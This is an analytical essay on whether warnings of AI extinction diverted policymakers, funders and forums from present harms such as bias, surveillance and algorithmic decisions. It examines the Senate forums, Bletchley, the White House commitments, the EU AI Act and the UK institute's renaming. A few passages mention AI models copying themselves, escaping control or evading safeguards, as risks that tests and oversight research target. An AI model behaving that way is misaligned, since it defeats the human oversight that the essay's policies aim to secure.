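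The guests at the eighth bipartisan Senate forum on AI included Janet Haven, who runs Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology; Renée Cummings, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who works on AI ethics; and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO's technology institute. Okezue Bell, of the group Fidutam, argued that discrimination and disinformation might "snowball" into existential dangers. By Bell's account, one of the most contentious questions was whether artificial general intelligence should be the main doomsday scenario. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Schumer's office, contains texts from fifteen of the guests, but none from Ballantyne, the only union official at the forum.

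Russell's account does not fit well with the claim that company heads use fear of extinction to get invited. He told Miller that several people had given a probability of zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in the matter. The guests included investors such as Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz and Andrew Ng of AI Fund. Russell said he was "a little surprised" that the senators had invited people with an interest in denying extreme risk to a discussion of extreme risk. He and DAIR both objected to the influence of guests with money in the industry, though DAIR was concerned about those who exaggerate the danger and Russell about those who dismiss it. Russell is also a partisan, and nobody published who had given which number.

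Only two senators besides the hosts came to any part of the doomsday forum, and five came to the one on national security that afternoon. The doomsday forum therefore took little, if any, of senators' time away from present harms.

Miller wrote that Schumer's opening remarks at the ninth forum mentioned China, its government or its investors eight times in about 450 words. Only three of the 21 guests came from a union or a civil liberties group, and she thought the forum was perhaps the least balanced of the nine. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union told her that security agencies had raced to adopt AI while enforceable safeguards had "barely taken shape". Karp, Schmidt and Eric Fanning of the aerospace association were the only guests from the September forum whom the senators invited back. If any argument helped business dominate a Senate forum after September, it was competition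 with China.

### Bletchley Park

The British government's AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023, fits the critics' description better. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had warned beforehand that "humanity could lose control of AI completely", Myers West and Kak wrote in *The Atlantic*. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023*, the meeting would consider the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development".

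UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of participants, names 120 governments and organisations:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Academia and civil society | 46 | Oxford, Stanford, Ada Lovelace Institute |
| Companies and related bodies | 40 | OpenAI, Tencent, Palantir |
| Foreign governments | 27 | United States, China, Kenya |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | United Nations, UNESCO |

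The government put universities, charities, think tanks and a funder into one group of 46, the largest, so it is hard to tell from the category whose views the group represents. Seven of the 46 work mainly on catastrophic risk or fund such work, among them the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. About as many, at least six, are known for work on rights and present harms: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute, Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Mozilla Foundation and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights.

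UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counts 34 technology companies among the forty industry bodies. Half of the forty had their headquarters in the United States. The forty also include Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and would fit better with the safety researchers. The list included no trade unions.

The agenda is more informative than the list of organisations, which doesn't show how many people each one sent or who spoke. On the first day, four roundtables discussed the misuse of frontier AI, unpredictable jumps in its abilities, loss of control over it, and its integration into society. Only the last had much room for present harms, and it too was about frontier models. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) expected election disruption, the erosion of social trust and worsening global inequality to come up. Older scoring programs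 that decide who gets a loan or a prison sentence fell outside all four roundtables. Kak's institute and Buolamwini's had been invited, but the meeting's subject excluded much of what they study.

### The letter to Rishi Sunak

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* gives its text and main signatories. Connected by Data, a campaign for a public say over data, coordinated the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), whose 48 member unions have 5.5 million members. Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy International and the AFL-CIO also signed. So did AI Now and Mozilla, although the government had included them on the summit's list.

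The letter described the summit as a closed event, "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the companies that now wanted to shape the rules. It gave examples of existing harms, such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans and discredited predictive policing. Its one request was that people with a wide range of expertise, and the communities most exposed to harm, should have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", at the summit and in the work that followed. It did not ask Sunak to drop frontier AI, and it argued that dealing with today's problems would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

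Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said it should not be "just tech bros and politicians" who shape the future of AI. Her description is unfair to the 46 universities and other bodies on the list, but unions were excluded, and the organisers' reasons don't explain this very well. Matt Clifford, who led the planning, said that Bletchley Park was small and the discussion had to be tightly focused. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that he meant to divide the places roughly among ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. The small venue limited the number of guests, but it doesn't explain why the organisers invited Sony and Salesforce and not the TUC.

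The government had a better reason for the narrow scope. It accepted that bias, misinformation and lost jobs were serious, but said that existing international and domestic work was the right place to deal with them. The European Union was already negotiating the AI Act, and on the day the summit opened, five union leaders were discussing jobs with American senators in Washington. A summit on one problem does not slight the others, just as a conference on malaria does not slight people with cancer. But this defence fails if the other meetings attract fewer ministers and less press, as the later Senate forums did.

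### Would the executives have come anyway?

The distraction argument depends on executives having been invited because of the warnings of catastrophe, and a list with too many executives on it does not prove that. Swoboda and colleagues' comparison with tobacco and energy executives counts against that explanation, because governments routinely consult the companies they regulate, which have lobbyists, technical knowledge and jobs to offer a politician's district.

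ChatGPT is another explanation for who was invited. By the spring of 2023 it had made a few companies famous, and any official trying to understand it would have wanted to meet OpenAI's chief executive. The Daily Beast complained in September that Congress was mostly concerned with programs that write text and make pictures, and was neglecting the older software that turns down Black and brown mortgage applicants. If so, the new product drew attention away from the older harms, and would have done so even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

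Heads of AI companies also attended later summits where safety was a weaker theme. Altman, Amodei and Pichai went to both the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In Paris, J.D. Vance, the American vice president, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. This is rough evidence that heads of AI companies don't need an extinction warning to get into a summit. But a few famous names don't show what share of the seats business had, and the companies were far richer and more powerful by 2026 than in 2023.

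Washington and Bletchley make a better comparison, because officials in both places had heard the same warnings in the same months. On 1 November, no unions attended the Bletchley meeting, while unions had a third of the seats at the morning forum in Washington. The warnings cannot explain that difference. Schumer chose a series of subjects and Sunak chose one, and those choices determined who was invited. The warnings may well have influenced Sunak's choice, and to that extent the critics have a case, but a politician who feared catastrophe could have chosen differently.

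### The critics' answer

Critics can accept that executives would have been invited anyway and still object that the warnings changed their standing, which a count of seats can't measure. Emily Bender told The Daily Beast that outsiders also know enough about AI to advise on its regulation, and that its builders are "among the last people" she wants Congress to consult. People discount what a tobacco executive says because he is an interested party, but they may treat the head of an AI laboratory as an expert when the warning is about a danger that only a few people claim to understand. The warnings may plausibly have had this effect, but to confirm it, someone would have to show that officials deferred to these executives more than to executives in other new industries. The evidence from the forums is mixed, and Hawley, for one, was not deferential.

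Another answer takes the risk of catastrophe seriously but disputes who the experts on it are. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a July 2023 editorial in *Science*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson noted that the big companies were reportedly investing in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harm from current products, and that Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the largest models. They argued that the field's technical agenda was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical approach" could limit both the current and the potential dangers. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying an AI system together with the people who use it, the firms that sell it and the institutions meant to supervise it.

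Suppose people worry that criminals will use a model to make a weapon. Its developer can train it to refuse, which is a technical task. But somebody also has to decide who gets access to the model, who inspects the developer, whether employees can safely report problems, and what happens if the company loses money by being careful. Unions, lawyers and people who study regulators know about these questions. If Lazar and Nelson are right, fear of catastrophe is a reason to invite more of them, and an official who invites only engineers and company heads has misunderstood the danger.

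This changes the original charge, because whose expertise counts now depends both on the catastrophic frame and on whether officials think of catastrophe as an engineering problem. AI safety researchers could agree with this without giving up any of their fears. Nelson spoke at Schumer's second forum three months after the editorial appeared, and the Institute for Advanced Study, where she is a professor, was on the Bletchley list. Raji was a delegate at Bletchley and also lists a civil rights roundtable that Senator Cory Booker held that year.

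However, these are all professional advocates and scholars, and the letter to Sunak had asked for seats for the communities themselves. The Senate probably came closest to this with Bonnie Castillo, a registered nurse who runs the union National Nurses United. After the third forum, she wrote that hospitals had for years been trying to replace nurses' judgement with algorithms prone to error and racial bias. She wanted employers to have to prove that such software is safe before using it.

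## Did lawmakers and funders turn away from present harms?

A seat at a forum matters mainly because rules and budgets may follow. Critics argue that warnings of catastrophe divert both from present harms. In their account, a government employs few people who understand AI. When ministers become alarmed about systems that nobody has built yet, those people spend their time on definitions, tests and reports for such systems. Officials can't say what a binding rule for an unbuilt machine should require, so they accept promises from the companies that intend to build it. The promises look like action and ease the pressure on ministers, while the program that wrongly rejects tenants keeps running under existing law.

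If lawmakers and funders turned away from present harms, the main AI measures since 2023 should contain little about bias, fraud, privacy or jobs, or address them more weakly than catastrophe. Foundations should also have given less money to groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League. A measure with many provisions on present harms would refute the claim that officials ignored them, but some attention could still have been diverted.

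### Eight promises to the White House

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments, which Hanna and Bender called toothless and too concerned with apocalypse. The White House's text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), partly supports their criticism. The commitments that mention particular models cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then meant models stronger than GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others.

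| Promise | What it guards against | Only for models beyond the 2023 frontier? |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release, with outside experts | Help with weapons and hacking, control of physical systems, self-copying; also bias | Yes |
| Share information with governments and other companies | Dangerous abilities, attempts to get round safeguards | No |
| Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model | Theft and leaks | Yes |
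| Reward outsiders who report faults | Any unsafe behaviour | Yes |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | Deception | Yes |
| Publish reports on abilities and limits | Misuse, dangerous abilities, bias | Yes |
| Do research on societal risks | Bias, loss of privacy, harm to children | No |
| Use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change | Nothing: it promises benefits | No |

Present harms come up in four of the eight promises, but a company could keep three of those four without changing anything it already sold. The fourth, on research, has no such limit, but in it the companies commit "generally" to things like advancing privacy. Palantir, which works for police forces and armies, signed with seven other companies that September. The testing promise covers only generative models, so it would not apply to a program that predicts where crimes will happen.

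Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The 16 companies that had signed by then averaged 53 per cent, with scores ranging from 83 for OpenAI to 13 for Apple. Protecting model weights is the promise most directly about keeping a dangerous model out of the wrong hands, so companies should have done well on it if fear of catastrophe had set their priorities. It had the lowest average of the eight, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper gives that average as 17 per cent in its summary and 22.9 in its results, but only the lower figure fits the scores it lists for individual companies.) A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements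 quiet.

The companies did not do noticeably better on present harms. Only Google and Inflection could show that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Wang and colleagues doubt that a promise as vague as the one on privacy and children means anything, and they note that nobody set up a way to monitor any of the eight promises.

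The fact that the promises were voluntary is weak evidence for the critics, because the same administration also used voluntary promises to address present harms. The White House's *Administration Actions on AI* lists promises from 28 health-care providers and insurers, and from AI companies about sexual images made or shared without consent. AI safety researchers also disliked the voluntary approach. In July 2023 Michael Depp, who worked on AI safety at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, regretted that the administration had acted mostly through "nonbinding statements or voluntary frameworks", in comments published by CNAS (2023). He said that going further would require Congress. Congress passes few laws on technology, which probably explains the use of voluntary promises better than fear of extinction does.

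Officials were still working on discrimination at the time. The White House's fact sheet on the day of the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), mentioned efforts to prevent algorithmic bias in home valuations and forthcoming rules for the government's own use of AI. We can't tell whether officials would have got further on discrimination that summer if nobody had been negotiating over self-copying models.

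### The executive order of October 2023

Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, is the best-known evidence against the critics, and Swoboda and colleagues rely on it. Four of its eight policy areas concern workers, civil rights, consumers and patients, and privacy. A fifth sets terms for the government's use of AI. Biden told the housing department to explain how the law against discrimination applies to software that screens tenants. He told the Labor Department to advise federal contractors about bias in automated hiring, and the attorney general to report on AI in policing and sentencing. The part on safety and security also covers fraud and deception by synthetic media.

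Some critics of AI companies liked the order. Joy Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive" and said that "we need a full-press approach given the scope of AI". Arvind Narayanan and his co-writers thought it was, on balance, good news for people who favour openness in AI. Others thought it would be hard to enforce, or that it dealt too much with uses of AI and too little with the data and development behind them. Buolamwini's reaction carries some weight because she had made the charge about legislators' attention that same month. But she was judging what the order contained, and she could not know what a White House less worried about catastrophe might have written.

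A better objection than the one about coverage is that the main new duty the order placed on private companies concerned future models. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, probably more than any existing model had used, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. The order addressed harms to tenants and job applicants only through guidance. Someone who compared only the force of the provisions would conclude that the order gave catastrophe priority over present harms.

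Differences in the president's legal powers explain much of this. Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. He had no comparable law to make landlords test their software. Landlords and employers were already subject to civil rights statutes, though, and explaining how an old statute applies to new software can be a great help to people who sue. In March 2024 the White House budget office also required federal agencies to stop, by that December, using AI that affects people's rights unless they had safeguards, including checks for discrimination, or obtained a waiver.

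The order rules out the strongest version of the distraction argument, in which fear of catastrophe completely displaces concern for present harms, but the warnings may still have diverted some attention. Nor does the order establish that the warnings increased attention to present harms, because its civil rights provisions continued work that began before them. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* dates from October 2022, and Biden had already told agencies to root out bias in new technologies.

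Legislatures have also acted on present harms. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fake ones made with AI. In California, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes the same season he vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk.

### The late changes to the EU's AI Act

The European Union wrote binding rules for both kinds of risk, starting with present harms. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with a list of high-risk uses that included hiring, credit scoring, welfare benefits, policing and border control. The proposal contained almost nothing on general-purpose models, which have many uses. The member states began adding provisions on them in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the European Parliament added its own in June 2023.

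Near the end of the negotiations, in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that makers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The December deal kept binding rules, with two tiers of obligations. All providers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also evaluate and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

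The high-risk list survived this last-minute work on the most powerful models, although a critic could say the work took up time that the negotiators owed to people harmed by ordinary software. By December the lawmakers had also added to the protections around the list. They banned building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet, as well as most software that infers emotions at work or school. They also required public bodies and some companies to assess the effects of high-risk systems on fundamental rights. The term "systemic risk" covers harm to fundamental rights as well as catastrophe.

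The act has gaps on present harms. A provider whose system is on the list can avoid most of the duties by deciding that the system poses no significant risk. Police can use live face recognition in public places in some circumstances. That exception is more likely to have come from governments that wanted their police to have this power than from worry about superintelligence. In the final talks, negotiators agreed early on the rules for models, then spent another long day arguing mainly about police use of AI. The timetable is slightly better evidence for the critics. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models that August, but lawmakers scheduled the duties on hiring and credit software for later.

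So the claim that officials accepted promises and left existing harms without binding rules is false in the case of Brussels. It is harder to say whether the high-risk rules would have been tighter without the argument over models. The three governments that wanted codes of conduct were worried about the competitiveness of European AI companies, and they would have been just as worried if nobody had mentioned extinction. But without the argument over models, Parliament and the Commission might have had more time and bargaining power left for the high-risk list.

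### Britain's institute drops bias

The critics have a much better case in Britain. In November 2023, when alarm about catastrophe was near its peak, the British government turned its taskforce on frontier AI into the AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the loss of human control. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper, set four priorities for its early tests: abilities that criminals or attackers could use, societal impacts, the security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. The societal impacts included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and harm to privacy. The institute then hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead its research on them. It was not a regulator,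 so its work gave nobody an enforceable right, but it did plan to test the most powerful models for bias.

On 14 February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but on understanding "the most serious risks posed by the technology". Kyle said there that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. The founding paper doesn't support either claim, because ministers had made bias part of one of the institute's four priorities.

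The critics predicted this pattern, in which an official ranks the risks, calls some of them the most serious, and drops discrimination from the list. Buolamwini had objected to that kind of ranking. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said the government seemed to be "signaling it no longer sees bias and discrimination as a priority concern", according to Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. He feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed.

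Kyle answered ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was already dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance (ways of checking that systems are trustworthy) and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds solutions to discrimination. But the amounts make this defence hard to accept. The government offered up to £400,000 when it launched the challenge in October 2023, and it had already put £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute.

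It is less clear why ministers dropped bias. They may have come to see AI mainly as a source of catastrophe, or they may have been responding to a change in politics. Donald Trump had returned to office in January, and within days of the announcement Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris summit. Meyer thinks the renaming was part of a strategy to align with Trump. The phrase "bias or freedom of speech" fits that explanation, since freedom of speech was not among the institute's original priorities and had become a common American complaint about AI rules.

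The timing also suggests that bias was dropped for political reasons. Sunak's government included it in November 2023, when he was warning about losing control of AI. If those warnings alone had pushed bias out, we would expect him to have omitted it then. His successors removed it fifteen months later, when ministers talked mostly about growth and security. The institute dropped harms that equality lawyers deal with but kept present harms that the police and security services deal with, including fraud and child sexual abuse images. Kyle created a criminal misuse team to work on these with the Home Office.

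Meyer was probably wrong to think that the institute had also stopped concentrating on AI that escapes control, which would have meant that it had turned away from both catastrophic risk and bias. In his letter Kyle cited Bengio's report on the danger that risks may come "from the models themselves", and said that the country could not afford to ignore it. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes the institute's first grants under its new name, which included money for the oversight and control of highly capable systems. So after the change of politics the institute dropped discrimination but kept loss of control, the most speculative of the four original priorities.

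Probably politics prompted the cut and the older ranking made it easy. Ministers had set up the institute to study frontier AI, with bias as an addition, so the work on bias could be dropped without anyone questioning the institute's purpose. The critics can count that as an indirect effect of the catastrophe frame. But without the warnings, Britain would probably have had no institute of this kind in 2023, and so no team there whose work on bias ministers could cut.

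Not all critics at the time blamed the catastrophe frame. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, instead warned in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) that the government might apply superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" and clear unsafe systems for military use. She also wanted testing insulated from partnerships with industry. On the day of the renaming, the government had announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore AI in public services.

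### What Trump's revocation adds

In the United States, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation ended both the reporting duty for the largest models and the instructions on tenants, workers and civil rights. Three days later he ordered a review of everything agencies had done under the order. If American officials had been neglecting present harms out of fear of catastrophe, the provisions on catastrophe should have outlasted the others, but they all ended together.

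The comparison shows that a government that dislikes regulating AI can remove both kinds of protection without any theory about which harms matter more. It makes the political explanation of the British decision more plausible, because bias was already out of favour in Washington for reasons unrelated to extinction. But it doesn't settle the British case, because Kyle belonged to a Labour government that had not set out to dismantle protections against discrimination, and he kept the kind of work on catastrophic risk that Trump's order removed.

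Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary commitments when Trump revoked the binding order. The commitments had no enforcement, so the new administration had little to repeal.

### The foundations' money

The December 2023 blog post that supplied the search figures also has a table comparing grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations in 2021 and 2023. The recipients were the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR and AI for the People, which works on racial justice.

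| Foundation | Recipient | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57m over 5 years | $1.33m over 3 years (August) |
| Ford | DAIR | $1.00m over 3 years | $1.10m over 2 years (August) |
| Ford | AI for the People | $0.30m | None listed |
| MacArthur | Algorithmic Justice League | None listed | $0.50m over 2 years |
| MacArthur | DAIR | $1.00m over 2 years | None listed |
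| MacArthur | AI for the People | $0.20m over 2 years | $0.35m over 2 years |
| Total | | $3.07m | $3.28m |

The author concluded that these groups did not seem to find it harder to raise money than before. The grants he listed partly support this. Ford's two August grants, made after the extinction statement, were both worth more per year than the ones before them. But the total rose by only 7 per cent, while American consumer prices rose by about 12 per cent. He listed no later grant to follow MacArthur's two-year grant to DAIR from 2021. With three recipients and two funders, one missing grant could change the conclusion, and the author included only the grants he could find.

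He also warned that foundations change course slowly, and that the MacArthur grants of 2023, which are dated only by year, may predate the pause letter. He thought the figures made the worst and fastest kind of diversion implausible, but that a milder, slower one was still possible. We also can't know from the figures what these groups would have received without the warnings, since Ford, for example, might have doubled its grants again.

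Foundations have made larger promises since. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million, with no timetable, for work on AI's present harms and its use in the public interest. Vice President Harris publicised the pledge in London on the day the Bletchley summit opened. The summit on catastrophe may have prompted the pledge, which would be crowding in, or the foundations may have saved an announcement they had already planned for the summit's opening day. In October 2025, ten foundations, again including Ford and MacArthur, pledged $500 million over five years under the name Humanity AI. Both figures are what the foundations said they would give, and some of the money may be for grants they would have made anyway.

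Warnings of catastrophe can also divert money from present harms only if both kinds of work draw on the same budget. Nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have given its money for research on catastrophic risk to DAIR. Diversion is more likely in public budgets, because the same ministry can pay for either kind of work. Britain's £100 million and £400,000 came from one department within a few months of each other. Even there, the taskforce's funding was probably new money that ministers found because they were alarmed, and without the alarm it might have gone to hospitals or not been spent.

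## Hype, market power and the shifting of blame from companies to machines

Some of the critics' complaints do not depend on reporters, legislators and foundations having limited time and money. Warnings of catastrophe might draw investors to the companies whose products already do harm, or help the largest companies get rules that shut out smaller ones. They might also teach people to blame machines for what companies and police forces do. Only the complaint about blame has much direct evidence, which comes from experiments with mixed results. The complaints about investment and market power rest mainly on plausible reasoning and on remarks by people with commercial interests.

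### Danger as an advertisement

"Doomsaying is great marketing", Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, wrote in a 2023 Undark op-ed that The Wire reprinted. He counts some signatories of the extinction statement as friends and thinks most of them are genuinely afraid. But he argues that a technology that could end humanity must be important, so any business or school without it will fear being left behind. Countries might reason the same way, and American policymakers could say that if AI is that powerful, China must not get there first because the United States invested too little or regulated too much.

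*Nature*'s editors made the same argument about a race between countries, in the passage that the AI Now Institute quotes. If the race brings in money and weakens regulation, companies can sell more products like those that already cause harm, under fewer rules. The extinction statement's comparison with nuclear war lends the argument some support, since the states that feared nuclear weapons also raced to build them.

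Fear of extinction did not start the AI race between the United States and China. Washington restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Warnings of extinction may have given the race a further justification, but politicians who dismissed them also wanted to win it. J.D. Vance, who played down safety at the Paris summit, was keener to win than most politicians.

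Swoboda and colleagues attribute the nearly eightfold rise in generative AI funding in 2023 to ChatGPT rather than to the warnings. The timing supports them, since Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the pause letter. The researchers add that many warnings don't portray AI as an all-powerful machine. A warning that a language model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon is poor advertising because it presents the model as a dangerous tool.

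Investment may also have caused some of the fear, as Swoboda and colleagues suppose. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which sides with the critics, says that an investment bubble amplifies the distraction. If so, investment and alarm would have risen together even if the warnings had no influence on investors.

In *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices* (2024), Campos-Martins looked for the events that move AI companies' share prices. She measured when the shares of major American AI companies swung together and excluded days when the whole economy moved. The remaining shocks coincided with acquisitions, product launches, new versions, and regulations or policies on AI. Her list does not include warnings of catastrophe, though governments sometimes announce policies because of such warnings. The share prices of large listed companies are also weak evidence about the private investors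 who funded most of the new laboratories.

The best evidence for the critics comes from investors themselves, three years later. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) reports the argument that existential risk, if anything, helps the companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. One interviewee, Singh, said that the attention to Anthropic's warnings was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the series of presentations a company gives to investors before it first sells shares to the public. This is close to what Calo predicted. But a few remarks do not show how much money anyone invested because of the warnings, and another interviewee said that investors were "all over the map".

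Sam Altman made the same accusation against a competitor in April 2026, after Anthropic said that its model Mythos Preview could find thousands of serious flaws in software. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, he compared Anthropic's marketing to building a bomb and then selling a shelter for $100 million. He conceded that some of the safety concerns were legitimate. Altman had signed the extinction statement himself, and OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers, so he had a stake in both the accusation and the concession. Anthropic was also warning about something its model could already do, so the case is weak evidence about warnings of extinction.

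OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders that month to tone down their rhetoric as some of them faced personal attacks, Angelo (2026) reported in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*. The company was not acting as if fear were simply good for business. Swoboda and colleagues had argued that a company that frightens the public on purpose risks more regulation now, which the strategy is supposed to prevent.

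### Licences and the largest companies

Regulatory capture occurs when companies shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out.

At the Senate hearing of 16 May 2023, Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke licences. He also asked for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and for audits by independent experts. Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter, warned the senators about regulatory capture, in which a heavy burden would keep small companies out while doing little for safety. That October, Andrew Ng said that large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models, which anyone can download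 and modify. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Both men had commercial reasons to oppose licences, since Ng's fund invests in AI start-ups and Meta was giving its models away.

The economic argument is sound. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in tests, lawyers and audits, whatever the size of the company. A firm with revenue of $20 billion would spend a thousandth of it on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The start-up might well give up or sell itself to the large firm. Altman said he did not want to burden smaller companies, and a threshold would exempt them at first. But the exemption would end when a start-up grew strong enough to compete with OpenAI, which is when the licence requirement would benefit OpenAI most.

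Large companies disagreed with one another, however. Christina Montgomery of IBM told the same senators that they should regulate particular uses of AI and did not need a new agency. Regulating uses would have covered hiring software and credit scoring, as the critics wanted.

Shutting out start-ups would not by itself harm tenants or job applicants. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists ways in which existential risk is said to serve companies, and one of them connects to these harms. Companies can appear to be asking for regulation while "lesser" technologies, which nobody thinks could end humanity, escape it. For example, a licence for the successor to GPT-4 would not regulate a program that rejects tenants.

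Many of the people who warned of catastrophe had no company to protect. Bengio is an academic, and Hinton left Google before he signed the extinction statement. More recently, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned with a public post that helped bring the debate about extinction to a much wider audience, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). None of them would gain from keeping start-ups out of the market. This answers the charge of bad faith, but *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* also claims that well-meaning academics can serve corporate interests unintentionally. A sincere warning from Bengio could make senators more willing to grant the licences that Altman wanted.

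The better test is how the companies responded when governments proposed binding rules. If they had raised the alarm to get rules that keep out competitors, they should have supported such rules, but they mostly opposed them. Eight days after the hearing, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he withdrew the threat within days. *Time* magazine reported the following month that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, the Californian bill on catastrophic risk. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval to release powerful models would be disastrous.

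This record is strong evidence against the idea that the companies wanted licences as a barrier. It fits better with Amba Kak's suspicion that they feared "Regulation today". A company gives up nothing by praising an agency that doesn't exist, and it can still fight a bill that a legislature is about to pass. But the California bill that OpenAI and Google fought existed because legislators took catastrophe seriously, so if the warnings were meant to spare the companies from regulation, they partly backfired.

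Congress never created the agency Altman proposed, so nobody can measure how it would have affected competition. The claim that it would have led to regulatory capture is a reasonable but untested prediction.

### "The algorithm erred"

DAIR's March 2023 statement objected to the pause letter's language as well as its priorities. Phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what software can do and make it sound human. According to DAIR, this "misattributes agency", because readers come to think that a sentient being produced the text. They then trust the system too much and blame it for the damage it does. DAIR therefore wrote that accountability lies with the builders. Freire and colleagues suggest that ordinary grammar encourages the same mistake, since we tend to see the subject of a verb like "says" as someone who means something.

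Saying that "the algorithm erred" in the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit leaves out what the police and the software's supplier did. Michigan's state police searched a grainy still from the shop's video with software supplied by DataWorks Plus. Detroit detectives then put Williams's photograph in a line-up, showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and arrested him. The *New York Times* reported these details in June 2020, along with a warning printed on the search result that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

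"The algorithm erred" is true, since the software did suggest the wrong man, but it leaves a reader nobody to question and nothing to change except the software. A description that includes the company and the police lets the reader ask whether DataWorks Plus had checked how often the software confuses Black men's faces, why the detectives ignored the warning, and who allowed a line-up in front of someone who hadn't been at the scene. Detroit's settlement with Williams addresses what the police did. It forbids them to arrest anyone because of a face-recognition match alone, which would protect people even if the software never improved.

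DAIR's phrase needs a small amendment in Williams's case, because the builders made a faulty product but the police who used it made the most serious mistakes.

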